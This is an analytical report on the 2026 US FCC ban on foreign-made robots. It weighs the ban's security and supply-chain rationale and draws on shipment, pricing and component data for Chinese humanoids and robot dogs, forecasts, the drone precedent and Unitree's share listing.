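Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (the think tank, not the robot company Foundation), argues that robots pose a security risk because they continuously sense their surroundings, take commands and updates over a network, and move about, in some cases handling objects. An attacker could therefore steal data, shut robots down or use them in physical attacks, and a manufacturer could withhold updates. Alden argues that a law requiring companies to store robot data in the United States would not be enough, because it would address only data theft, and only if the robot had no hidden channel back to its maker.

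Security tests support this premise by showing that strangers could take over Unitree's robots and watch through DJI's vacuums. Gavin Kenneally, chief executive of Ghost Robotics, goes further in *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026), saying, "Spyware on Chinese robots inside the US is an active fact." The closest public evidence is that Unitree's G1 sends undisclosed reports on its own condition. Kenneally's company sells a competing robot dog, which had serious flaws of its own.

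John Strand, who owns a security company, finds the ban arbitrary because phones, cars and industrial control systems have the same weaknesses. "If it has software, it will have vulnerabilities," he says in ClearanceJobs' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Robots Over Security Risks* (2026). But a humanoid working in a power station, unlike a phone, could walk over to a valve and close it. This reply works poorly for a robot vacuum, whose camera and microphone are not obviously worse than a phone's. Alden considers the security case strongest for humanoids and quadrupeds. He compares importing highly autonomous ones to importing foreign soldiers, though the comparison fits machines that may exist in the future better than it fits a G1.

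### What a factory's location reveals about software

The determination, as quoted by ClearanceJobs, warns that buyers have "limited visibility into the development practices and software provenance" of foreign robots. A manufacturer might therefore leave vulnerabilities open, withhold updates or change what the robot does. Buyers do have limited visibility into Unitree's robots, but they can rarely inspect an American company's closed software either.

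The rule also considers only the origin of the hardware, so it does not test for the risk cited to justify it. Engineers in Hangzhou could write and update the software of a robot built in Ohio without bringing it under the ban. Companies seeking a Conditional Approval must tell the Department of War where their firmware comes from and who is responsible for updates, according to Morgan Lewis, but the maker of the Ohio robot never has to apply. This is a serious gap, because whoever can change a robot's software is best placed to use it against its owner.

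### What Chinese law requires

Robert Little, a robotics adviser, suggests that the government went further than banning a few companies because it sees a risk beyond any one of them, arising from "the Chinese government's authority over companies operating in China" (Demaitre, 2026, *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*).

This claim usually rests on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Separate Chinese rules, in force since September 2021, require makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The state could therefore learn of an accidental flaw in a robot's software before the robot's owners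 had a patch.

The law does not mention backdoors, and its Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organizations. Huawei made a similar argument to the FCC in 2018, submitting a declaration by two Chinese lawyers that the state could not compel it to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, answered in 2019 that the wording of statutes does little to restrain the Chinese government. Clarke's argument seems stronger, but it also makes Article 7 weaker evidence than supporters of the ban suppose. Their case really depends on China's political system, in which no independent court would protect a company that refused to cooperate.

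Unitree executives acknowledged in a stock exchange filing receiving money from military-linked programs, according to *FCC Confronts Chinese-Produced Power Inverters and Robots* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. This funding makes it more plausible that the company would cooperate with the Chinese state, but it is not evidence that the state has asked Unitree to tamper with a robot.

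The argument from Chinese law doesn't match the ban's scope. It doesn't justify excluding a German company's robot, unless Chinese parts or software give Beijing access to it. But it would apply to robots that Unitree built in the United States, which could pass the FCC's test.

### Dependence on foreign supply

The supply-chain finding would matter even if every foreign robot were secure. According to K&L Gates, the determination describes advanced robotics as critical to defense, homeland security and reindustrialization. If American factories relied on robots from one country, its government could withhold machines, spare parts or updates during a dispute. Beijing has shown that it is willing to use trade this way. It responded to the FCC's measures in part by tightening controls on exports of drones and key drone parts to the United States, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's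 *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Countermeasures Against the U.S. Federal Communications Commission*.

For humanoids, though, most of this dependence has not yet developed. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre that most Chinese humanoid companies had not yet entered the US market. American researchers and startups are an exception, as Alden reports that they already rely overwhelmingly on Unitree's humanoids. Supporters of the ban treat the limited dependence so far as a reason to act now. FDD argues against waiting until the only remedy is to remove and replace equipment already in use, as the United States had to do with Huawei's.

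Much of the dependence is on foreign parts, which is a harder problem for the government. Georg Stieler, another robotics adviser, lists actuators, reducers (the gears that turn a motor's speed into force), batteries, sensors and rare-earth magnets, and China dominates magnet production. The FCC's rule counts foreign parts by cost, which is a poor measure of how badly a factory needs them. Suppose 80% of a humanoid's component cost is American and Chinese magnets account for 2%. The robot would easily pass, but the factory couldn't keep making it without the magnets.

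The government may not know which shortages would hurt most. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, warned in a comment to federal officials that estimating demand for robots and their components is "nearly impossible." Companies seldom publish what they buy, and robots have no standard list of parts.

### Robots from allied countries

All three incidents in the determination appear to involve Chinese robots, but the ban applies equally to South Korean and German ones. Samuel Reeves, chief executive of FORT Robotics, told Koetsier that the ban is too broad and needlessly affects allies. Even some people who want tougher action on China distinguish between Chinese and allied robots. In a comment to the Department of Commerce, FDD (2025) warned about dependence on Chinese industrial robots and the security flaws they might bring. It attributed America's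 trade imbalance in industrial robots mainly to allies' long specialization and to foreign investment, and did not present the imbalance as a comparable threat.

Supporters can answer that an allied manufacturer may move production to the United States or ask for an exemption, as Husqvarna did for its lawn mowers. But Morrison Foerster warns that an application would probably fail if the applicant relied heavily on Chinese suppliers, whatever it promised to build in America.

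This shows that allied companies may be able to cope with the ban, but it does not support the claim in the findings that all foreign-produced robots, including theirs, are dangerous. A South Korean factory might even make the United States safer by providing another source of supply if China stopped exporting.

A better defense is that exempting allied countries would let Chinese companies sell through those countries, or let allied companies sell machines made mostly of Chinese parts. That is a real problem, but the government could deal with it by counting American and allied parts together, as the Department of War does in its own purchasing.

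### Models already on sale

Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, told ClearanceJobs that authorized robots already in American networks depend on the same updates and remote access as those the FCC now refuses to authorize. He called a ban without a plan for the robots already in use "a procurement policy dressed up as a security measure". Under the ban, Unitree can still sell an authorized robot with a known Bluetooth flaw, but the FCC will not authorize a new model that fixes it.

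FDD supports the ban but makes nearly the same complaint. It calls the older equipment "functionally identical and equally dangerous" and wants the FCC to revoke approvals for products made by foreign adversaries.

The usual reply is that removing these robots would disrupt the work of people who bought them in good faith, and that continued patching makes the robots safer. These are convincing reasons to let a laboratory keep its robot dog, but they don't justify letting dealers import more. The FCC could have stopped further imports without affecting existing owners.

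Allowing software updates also conflicts with the rest of the argument. The determination warns that a foreign manufacturer could misuse updates, yet the FCC's waiver lets that manufacturer keep issuing them until at least 2029. Owners who install the updates still have to trust the manufacturer, but without them their robots would be exposed to outside attackers. The FCC evidently considers outside attackers the more immediate danger, which is probably right for most owners.

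### Whether testing would be enough

Matt Wyckhouse, founder of the security company Finite State, supports the ban but told ClearanceJobs that the government should also assess the devices themselves. The determination's examples support his point, because outsiders found each problem by examining a product. A competent test before sale could have found the same problems, as well as the flaws in the American Vision 60, which the ban does not address.

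Testing cannot guarantee that a product will stay the same, because a robot that passes can later receive a malicious update. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says hardware poses a similar problem, because a laboratory can take apart one robot and find it clean, but somebody may have altered the next one.

Regulators could reduce the risk from updates by having an independent laboratory review each one and requiring robots to reject any that the laboratory had not signed. This would be slow and expensive, and a reviewer could still miss something. It would not protect against an altered chip, but the ban does little about that either, since a robot that counts as domestic may still contain processors from Chinese companies that are not on the Covered List.

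### Security and industrial policy

Officials have been fairly open about wanting to help American manufacturers. In a statement from the Select Committee on China, Moolenaar said the ban "protects our country and strengthens our nation's robotics industry". In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of favorable statements, Senator Jim Banks and Representative Elise Stefanik both mention reindustrialization. It also includes praise from Boston Dynamics and Standard Bots, two robot makers that stand to gain from less foreign competition.

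The exemption process also serves both security and domestic manufacturing. Sidley reports that the onshoring plan must state how many square feet of factory space the applicant will add, and that the plan then becomes the benchmark for quarterly progress reports. This requirement promotes domestic manufacturing, but adding factory space does not make a robot harder to hack.

Alden welcomes the result, which he calls "a protected commercial market", and hopes it will produce an "American Unitree", a cheap and open robot that no US company can now rationally try to build against subsidized Chinese competition. He takes the decision to cover every foreign country as a sign that the Department of War had industrial policy in mind.

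A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in China Daily's *China opposes US over import ban* (2026) said that the measures are presented as non-discriminatory but in fact suppress Chinese companies. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry argued that protectionism would not make the United States more competitive, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. overstretching concept of national security* (2026). China has an obvious interest in saying that the ban targets its companies, but the claim is hard to dismiss. Krell told ClearanceJobs in July that no Chinese manufacturer had received an exemption for drones or routers.

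The security concern may be valid even if the rule is also meant to protect US manufacturers. If protection were the only aim, it would be odd for the rule to leave out fixed factory arms and let dealers keep importing older Chinese models. But the cybersecurity finding cannot explain why a German motor counts against a robot built in Ohio.

The supply-chain finding can explain it if the aim is to depend on no other country. The two motives are difficult to separate, since a country that wants to stop relying on foreign robots has to build its own. A ban may not achieve this. Stieler points out to Demaitre that after years of restrictions on DJI, the United States still has no competitive maker of mass-market consumer drones.

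### Three alternatives

The government could instead have banned particular companies, banned robots from particular countries, or required every robot to pass a security test. The table compares these options with the current rule.

| Measure | Spying, sabotage and takeover | Dependence on foreign supply |
|---|---|---|
| Present ban, by place of production | Keeps out new foreign hardware, but not older models or foreign software on American-built robots | Reduces it most for finished robots, less reliably for critical parts |
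| Ban by company | Keeps out manufacturers with known problems, but not their rivals or new brands | Reduces it little, because buyers can switch to another Chinese company |
| Ban by country | Can cover every manufacturer under Beijing's authority, including its foreign factories and its software | Reduces dependence on China, and on its parts if the ban includes them |
| Mandatory security certification | Reduces flaws in robots from every country, but is weak against a manufacturer that later turns hostile | Does not reduce it |

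A ban on specific companies is the easiest to justify with evidence, since officials can point to what a named manufacturer did, but it is also the easiest to get around. A ban on specific countries fits the argument based on Chinese law much better than the present rule does, particularly if it covers software.

Of the four, only certification would deal with bad engineering in American robots. The European Union is moving toward this with its Cyber Resilience Act, which will require makers of connected products to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to provide security updates. The Act's main requirements apply from December 2027.

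A ban on Chinese-controlled robots, combined with certification for all others, would probably protect Americans from cybersecurity risks better than the present rule and do less harm to allies. The choice is harder for supply risks, because only a rule based on place of production also reduces dependence on South Korea and Germany. But the government has publicly given little reason to fear that dependence. If the danger is that Beijing could cut off robots or parts, a ban aimed at China that includes critical components would address it more directly.

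## What shipment, price and component figures show

Before the ban, Chinese companies made most of the world's humanoids, but only a small part of their output went to the United States. American buyers relied on China mainly for research robots, robot dogs and parts.

### Humanoids shipped in 2025

Companies shipped about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to a count by the research firm Omdia cited in *China’s robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (Chan, 2026). Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000. Tesla, Figure and similar US companies each shipped a few hundred at most.

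The usual figure for China's share of humanoid robots is 85%. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) traces it to the bank Barclays, which estimated that China accounted for about 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025. Deployments count robots in use rather than robots made, and "China" could mean either the country where the robots are used or the country whose companies built them. Demaitre puts China's share of all humanoids shipped to date at 80% to 90%.

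Company records suggest that Chinese makers' share was at least that high. Unitree's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the draft prospectus for its Shanghai listing, reports that the company shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025. It also puts sales by a rival, UBTech, at 1,079 full-size humanoids. With AGIBOT's 5,000 or more, these three Chinese companies account for at least 77% of Omdia's total.

If Chinese makers accounted for only 85% of humanoid shipments, companies elsewhere must have shipped about 2,250 humanoids. That would take seven or eight makers shipping 300 each, and even Tesla and Figure may not have shipped 300.

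### Why the counts disagree

Shipment estimates for the first half of 2026, the last full half-year before the ban, differ widely. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's figures, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three other totals. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figure for AGIBOT.

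| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Of which AGIBOT |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | Not given |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | Not given |

The highest figure exceeds the lowest by more than half, even though it excludes all makers outside China. IDC has a higher world total than Counterpoint but a lower number for AGIBOT, so the gap between them isn't just due to one firm counting more generously. Their growth rates also imply different totals for the first half of 2025, about 4,700 humanoids for IDC (432% growth) and about 5,500 for Counterpoint (nearly 300%).

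All the estimates show very fast growth. Counterpoint's later count put shipments at more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). The article warns that many such estimates rely on companies' own reports.

The counts disagree partly because they define humanoids differently. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) points out that Unitree's 2025 figure excludes wheeled robots with two arms. Including them would favor makers such as AGIBOT, which also sells wheeled models. Counting only full-size humanoids would shrink Unitree's lead, because its best seller, the G1, is medium-sized, while UBTech's 1,079 robots were all full-size.

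A company's total also depends on whether it covers robots made, shipped or sold. Unitree made 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215. Sales were lowest because some customers had not yet signed for or accepted their robots by the end of the year. Sales figures could also understate the output of a company like Tesla, which has its own factories to put humanoids in, because robots it keeps may never be counted as sold.

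Some figures count robots by destination and others by maker. IDC attributes 77.9% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 to China, apparently as a market. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the share by maker for the same months. Both figures can be right if Chinese companies exported about a fifth of the world's humanoids. However, AGIBOT's 8,600 robots in IDC's figures can be 45% of a Chinese market of about 19,000 only if AGIBOT sold almost nothing abroad, which fits badly with exports on that scale.

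Unitree sold nearly five times as many humanoids as UBTech in 2025, but the two companies had similar revenue from them. Unitree took in 868 million yuan, and the percentages in its prospectus imply that UBTech took in about 822 million.

None of these counts measures how useful the robots are. Unitree names research, education and performances among the main uses of its humanoids, and warns investors that large-scale commercial use may take longer than expected. It had not yet put its own general-purpose AI model for controlling robots into its products on a large scale. China's share of shipments is therefore good evidence of its manufacturing capacity but weak evidence that its humanoids do more useful work than American ones.

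### Unitree's sales in the United States

The effect of a US ban depends more on Chinese makers' sales to Americans than on the world total. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports the US share of Unitree's revenue, shown in the percentages below, from the company's updated prospectus of July 2026. Multiplying these percentages by Unitree's revenue gives its approximate US sales. Conversions to dollars here and below use 7 yuan to the dollar.

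| Year | Unitree's revenue | US share | US sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 159 million yuan | 18.39% | 29 million yuan ($4 million) |
| 2024 | 393 million yuan | 19.54% | 77 million yuan ($11 million) |
| 2025 | 1,699 million yuan | 13.30% | 226 million yuan ($32 million) |

Unitree's US sales nearly tripled in 2025, but the US share of its sales fell because sales inside China grew even faster. Unitree attributes the growth in China partly to its robots' appearance in the televised Spring Festival gala. The draft prospectus shows the same shift among its largest customers. A North American buyer ranked first in 2023 and another ranked third in 2024, but none was in the top five in 2025.

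If US customers bought the same mix of products as everyone else, at the same average prices, their 13.30% share of Unitree's sales would equal about 700 humanoids and 3,000 robot dogs in 2025. This estimate is rough because the percentages don't give unit counts, and US buyers may have paid more per robot or preferred different models. But even half that number of humanoids would be in the same range as Tesla's or Figure's shipments to all customers.

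There is no comparable US figure for AGIBOT. Since most Chinese humanoid companies had not yet entered the US market, Unitree probably made most of the Chinese humanoids sold there.

Ma reports that when the ban took effect, the FCC had already authorized Unitree's main products, including the G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and the Go2, B2 and A2 robot dogs. Therefore, not all of the $32 million was at risk at that point.

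### Robot dogs

The analysts' counts of humanoids exclude robot dogs, Unitree's best-selling robots. Unitree sold 23,037 robot dogs in 2025, more than four for every humanoid it sold, and 33,294 over three years. Deep Robotics, a Chinese rival, sold 4,195 four-legged or wheel-legged robots in the same three years.

Unitree produced even more robot dogs in 2025, 26,032 in total. The company says the gap is mainly stock it had sent to the Chinese retailer JD.com, which pays after a sale. A count of shipments could therefore include thousands of robot dogs that were still in a warehouse.

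No equivalent public count appears to exist for Boston Dynamics' Spot or Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, so a precise Chinese share of the world robot dog market is not available. Unitree's description of itself as the leader is plausible, but it is the company's own claim to investors.

Robot dogs made up about four-fifths of the legged robots Unitree sold in 2025 but less than half of its revenue. Humanoids' share of revenue had grown from 1.88% in 2023 to 51.78%, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). By revenue, the ban mainly concerns humanoids, but an American laboratory or police force is more likely to own a Unitree robot dog than a Unitree humanoid.

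### What the robots cost to buy and to make

Unitree's draft prospectus gives average prices and total production costs, from which it is possible to work out an average cost per robot.

| Year | Humanoid: average price | Humanoid: average cost | Robot dog: average price | Robot dog: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $84,800 | $10,500 | $5,500 | $3,100 |
| 2024 | $37,200 | $11,400 | $4,600 | $2,200 |
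| 2025 | $23,800 | $8,800 | $4,300 | $1,900 |

The 2023 figures for humanoids cover only five robots. After that, the average price fell largely because Unitree introduced the G1, which is smaller and cheaper than its first humanoid, the H1. Unitree also cut prices in 2025 as more companies entered the market.

These averages differ from what an American would pay because they mix cheap models with expensive ones and include sales to dealers, who add their own margin. US buyers may also have to pay tariffs and shipping.

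American prices are harder to compare because many makers negotiate with each customer. Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics do not appear to publish a price at which anyone can order a humanoid. Two US companies have announced prices:

- Boston Dynamics put Spot on general sale in 2020 at $74,500, about 17 times Unitree's average price for a robot dog in 2025. But most of Unitree's robot dogs are consumer models, and Spot competes with its more expensive industrial ones.
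- 1X, a humanoid maker based in California, opened orders for its Neo household robot in October 2025 at $20,000, slightly less than Unitree's average humanoid.

Public prices are rare among Chinese humanoid makers too. Of the five largest, only Unitree sells to British buyers at published prices, according to Modern Robotics. The claim that Chinese humanoids are much cheaper therefore depends heavily on one company's prices. It is well founded for small robot dogs and research humanoids, but little public evidence covers large factory humanoids.

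American supporters of the ban often attribute the low prices to subsidies. Unitree's accounts give limited support to that explanation. In 2025 it sold its humanoids for about 2.7 times what they cost to make, so it was not selling them at a loss. It recorded 17.7 million yuan in government grants, about 1% of its revenue. It could still have received substantial indirect help through cheap inputs from subsidized suppliers, purchases by state universities or state-backed investment, which these figures would not show.

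Unitree attributes its low costs to designing its own motors, reducers and laser scanners, and to using some of the same parts in its humanoids and robot dogs. A company that already builds 26,000 robot dogs a year can therefore make a humanoid's parts more cheaply than one that starts with a few hundred humanoids.

### Where the parts come from

Materials made up 82% of Unitree's production costs across all its products in 2025, and the company says the proportion is higher for humanoids. A humanoid that costs $8,800 to make would therefore need at least $7,200 of materials.

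Much of that goes into the joints. An actuator, the unit that moves a joint, typically combines several parts:

1. An electronic driver controls the current from the battery to the motor.
2. Current in the motor's coils creates a magnetic field, which pushes against permanent magnets and turns the motor.
3. A reducer trades the motor's speed for turning force.
4. A sensor called an encoder measures the joint's angle, so that the robot's software can correct the movement.

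Unitree builds all of these into a single housing. A humanoid needs one such unit for almost every joint, so its maker depends heavily on a supply of motors and reducers.

The robotics adviser Georg Stieler considers several foreign parts, from actuators to batteries, to be America's main dependencies, but he gave Demaitre a figure only for rare-earth magnets. China refines more than 90% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes more than 90% of sintered permanent magnets, which are formed by pressing and heating metal powder. New mines outside China would not end this dependence by themselves, because other countries would also have to refine the ore and make the magnets.

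Stieler's figure covers magnets for all uses, including cars and wind turbines. It shows that a US robot maker looking for another supplier would compete with other industries for a small supply, but it does not measure how many Chinese magnets American robots contain.

American companies also use larger Chinese assemblies. Chan reports that in June 2026 the US chip company Nvidia presented a reference design, a model for other developers to follow, for a humanoid that uses Unitree's chassis. A company that assembled this design in the United States would probably have trouble passing the domestic production test, because the chassis accounts for much of a humanoid's cost.

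Unitree also depends partly on imports. It bought imported materials through Chinese agents, and they made up about 20% of its spending on materials. It warns investors that tighter US export controls could interrupt this supply.

### What the domestic content test could cost US makers

Makers do not publish what the same humanoid would cost with and without Chinese parts, but simple arithmetic shows how the domestic content threshold of 65%, rising to 75% in 2029, would affect them.

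Suppose a company in Ohio builds a humanoid from $7,000 of Chinese parts and has to replace just enough of them to pass. The table shows how much it must replace, and its new parts bill, if American equivalents cost the same, twice as much or three times as much.

| Price of American parts | Chinese parts to replace, through 2028 | New parts bill | Chinese parts to replace, from 2029 | New parts bill |
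|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinese | 65% | $7,000 | 75% | $7,000 |
| Twice as much | 48% | $10,400 | 60% | $11,200 |
| Three times as much | 38% | $12,400 | 50% | $14,000 |

The percentages refer to the original $7,000. If American parts cost three times as much, for example, the company would replace $2,680 of Chinese parts with American ones costing about $8,030. The remaining $4,320 of Chinese parts would be just under 35% of the new total.

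Because the test measures cost, the company needs fewer American parts if those parts are expensive. A maker could pass with Chinese parts in most of the robot if it bought a few very expensive American components. The threshold is therefore easier to reach than it first appears, but a maker that switches to a cheaper American supplier could fall below it.

The extra cost matters most for cheap robots. An additional $5,400 for parts would add more than a fifth to the price of a $23,800 humanoid, even if the maker added no margin. The parts in a $4,300 robot dog cost perhaps $1,500, so a similar proportional increase in parts costs would add about $1,100. A maker of $75,000 industrial robots could absorb either amount more easily.

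Chinese magnets may not count against a US robot maker. The purchasing regulation counts only components that go directly into the finished product, so an actuator that a supplier makes in the United States would probably count as American at its full price, even with Chinese magnets inside.

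## Forecasts of the ban's effects and what has happened since

In the weeks after the ban, most analysts expected it to do little harm to Chinese robot makers, but they disagreed about whether it would help American ones. Since then, Unitree has listed its shares and reported rapid growth, and a leading US distributor has stopped selling Unitree's robots. Dealers can still import the older models, so most of the predicted effects have not had time to appear.

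### What analysts and companies expected

The forecasts about Chinese makers came mainly from research firms, which sell data to the industry and have no obvious stake in the outcome. Lian Jye Su of Omdia expected the ban to disrupt US sales in the short term but to have a "minimal" effect overall, John Liu reports in the CNN story *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*. Su said Chinese companies had been realistic about their chances in America and many were looking to Europe instead. Rueben Scriven of Interact Analysis expected little short-term effect on Chinese companies, but told Demaitre that they were concentrating on Asia and the Pacific.

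Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, took the loss more seriously, telling Chan that the ban closes off an important future market and protects US developers from price competition. But he did not expect it to slow China's humanoid industry much, given its large manufacturing base and other export markets.

Interact Analysis also found that the United States was the largest foreign destination for Chinese humanoids in 2025, which seems slightly at odds with these views. They can both be true if Unitree made most of those sales and its rivals had barely begun to export.

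Opinions about American makers varied more. Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research told Liu that Tesla, Figure and Boston Dynamics would "greatly benefit". Evan Beard, chief executive of the New York company Standard Bots, was delighted. He said that subsidized foreign robots would not be allowed to dominate the US market as foreign solar products had, and that his company had asked the White House and Congress for this kind of action. Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms* reported that he was taking calls from prospective customers late into the night of the announcement. But Standard Bots makes industrial arms, which the rule excludes when they are fixed in place, so the ban protects the company less than his enthusiasm suggests.

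Brad Porter, who runs the US robot maker Cobot, called the ban a "sensible first step" but told Koetsier that "protection and leadership are different things".

Stieler expected the ban to slow American work on AI for robots because it would cut startups and researchers off from future cheap Chinese machines before comparable Western ones existed. He also saw an opportunity for US suppliers, and for manufacturers in allied countries that could move production to America or win an exemption.

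Scriven thought the ban would hurt the US humanoid industry for a different reason: Americans had been learning what humanoids are from cheap Chinese models at promotions and shows. This argument seems weaker. A dancing robot draws a crowd but gives a factory manager little evidence about whether a humanoid can do useful work, and the models already authorized can still appear at these events.

American makers also face a supply-chain problem, because many use Chinese parts or do some assembly abroad. Andrew Kang, chief executive of RoboStrategy, which invests in robot companies, told Semafor that the new limits were "almost impossible to solve for in the short term". His firm's investments give him a reason to want a looser rule.

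OpenMind, a robot software developer, made the most alarming prediction. It suggested to Koetsier that prices could triple, raising the price of a $50,000 robot to $150,000. OpenMind benefits from a supply of cheap hardware. In June it showed its software in a shop alongside robots from Unitree, AGIBOT and other Chinese companies (Vivien Liu, 2026, *General-purpose pop-up robot store opens in New York, featuring Chinese makers*).

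Tripling looks too high as a general estimate. Even if American parts cost three times as much as Chinese ones, a US maker using only Chinese parts would spend about 77% more on parts if it replaced just enough of them to pass the domestic production test. A buyer who had to switch from a cheap Chinese robot to an existing American one could face a larger price increase, but that gap existed before the ban.

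### IDC's worst case

IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) contains the most detailed forecast. The research firm compared its ordinary forecast of US robot sales with a scenario in which the ban lasts until 2030. The table shows how many fewer robots would be sold in that scenario.

| Robots | Below forecast in 2027 | Below forecast in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
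| Household cleaning | 4% | 18% |
| Professional and commercial | 29% | 43% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 58% |

These falls are relative to the baseline forecast, not to today's sales. In the scenario, the US market for the three categories together still grows by about 9% a year, instead of 13%. IDC puts the lost revenue across all three at more than $6 billion between 2026 and 2030. Koetsier's summary wrongly attributes that sum to humanoids alone.

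The forecast for humanoids contradicts Mandal's optimism, at least for the next few years. IDC does not expect US companies to reach mass production until the end of 2028, so they could not replace the banned Chinese robots before then. It also says that even Figure, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics depend on Chinese parts and materials. In the scenario, Chinese makers send more of their robots to Europe, and sales in China hardly change.

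IDC calls this its worst case, but it assumes that foreign companies will keep their authorized models attractive by updating their appearance, hardware and software without new authorizations. The FCC's waiver allows this only for software. A vacuum maker that cannot fit a better motor or sensor would lose customers sooner than IDC expects. But the shortfall would be smaller if the Department of War granted many exemptions.

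### The drone precedent

The closest precedent is the long US effort to restrict Chinese drones, especially DJI's. Stieler considers it a warning, pointing out that the US has no competitive maker of consumer drones and that the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023.

The date of Skydio's exit weakens the comparison. In 2023 the federal government restricted DJI's access to American technology and some official purchases of its drones, but consumers could still buy the latest DJI model. Skydio therefore still faced DJI's full competition when it stopped selling to consumers. It kept making drones for companies, police forces and the military, which had more reason to avoid Chinese equipment. Its exit is good evidence that limits on government purchases do not create a consumer industry, but little evidence of what a ban covering the whole market would do. Drones have been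 under such a ban only since December 2025.

The newer ban's effect on DJI is hard to measure, partly because the company is privately owned and does not publish its US sales. The FCC left already authorized drones on sale, as it later did with robots, so Liu goes too far in writing that the ban effectively cut DJI off from the US market. DJI's retreat also began before the FCC acted. It held back its Mavic 4 Pro from the United States in May 2025, seven months before the listing, when tariffs and customs delays were already disrupting its American business. Those tariffs also make it hard to tell how much of any later price rise came from the ban.

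There is similarly little evidence of how US drone makers have fared. Demaitre describes the country as rebuilding production capacity it had mostly lost to China about a decade earlier. The FCC's exemptions have so far favored DJI's American and allied competitors, but an exemption only permits sales and does not show that a company has customers.

Skydio's experience after 2023 may be more useful to robot makers. In October 2024 China sanctioned the company over sales to Taiwan, and Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone because it relied on a Chinese supplier. A US humanoid maker that buys its motors or magnets in China could face a similar shortage.

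Robots differ from drones in several ways that matter to the forecast:

- The robot ban, unlike the one for drones, does not cover separate parts, so US makers can keep using Chinese ones up to the cost limit.
- DJI had already won a large consumer market. According to Semafor, Chinese humanoids in the United States serve almost solely for entertainment and research, so American makers have fewer lost customers to win back, but also less proven demand to inherit.
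- Skydio was a startup competing with an established giant. The American humanoid makers include Tesla, which can pay for years of development without selling a robot.

Overall, the drone precedent supports Stieler's general point that keeping out a competitor does not build an industry. The market-wide drone ban is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell how much such a ban helps.

### Unitree's listing and its first results

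On 31 July, three days after the ban, Unitree updated the prospectus for its share listing in Shanghai. According to Ma, the company warned that the United States might bar its future models and that the FCC might also revoke authorizations for those already on sale. Unitree told investors that it could still sell its main products in the United States for now.

Unitree had filed for its Shanghai listing in March, so the ban did not prompt it. The listing also succeeded despite the ban. In August, investors who knew about the FCC's decision agreed to pay 150.80 yuan a share. The company raised about 6.1 billion yuan (roughly $900 million), more than the 4.2 billion it needed for its planned projects. On 19 August, the first day of trading, the shares opened at 1,100 yuan and closed 460% above the issue price (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates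 China’s hard-tech path*). The closing price valued Unitree at about $50 billion.

Mandal had suspected that Washington timed the ban with such listings in mind, since several Chinese humanoid makers were preparing them. There is no public evidence for this, and the ban did not frighten off Unitree's investors.

The jump in the share price is still poor evidence about the ban. Unitree was already worth 219 times its annual earnings at the issue price, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026), and more than 1,200 times at the first day's close. Investors who pay that much are betting on a distant future in which US sales of $32 million a year would matter little. Large first-day gains are also common for Chinese technology companies. Shares in the chip designer Moore Threads, for example, rose by more than 400% on their Shanghai debut in December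 2025.

The price has since swung widely. It stood at 666 yuan on 29 October, after rising more than 65% in seven trading days, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). During that rebound, JPMorgan more than doubled its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028, from 41,600 to 111,600, citing a prediction by Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, that a breakthrough in AI for robots could come within one to three years. None of these price movements has an obvious connection to the FCC.

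#### What the third quarter can tell

Unitree's sales are a better test of what Su and Li predicted. TechNode's *Unitree’s first post-IPO report shows quarterly revenue growth of nearly 70%* (2026) gives revenue of 665 million yuan for July to September, the first quarter that includes the ban. Revenue grew nearly 70% that quarter, compared with 48.5% in the first half of the year.

Profit fell by about 17% in the same quarter. Zhang (2026), in *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%*, attributes this mainly to research spending, which was three and a half times its level a year earlier as Unitree hired staff and paid for computing power to train AI models. Production costs also grew faster than revenue over the first nine months, which cut the gross margin from about 60% to 54%. Lower prices or a different mix of products could explain the lower margin even if the ban had no effect.

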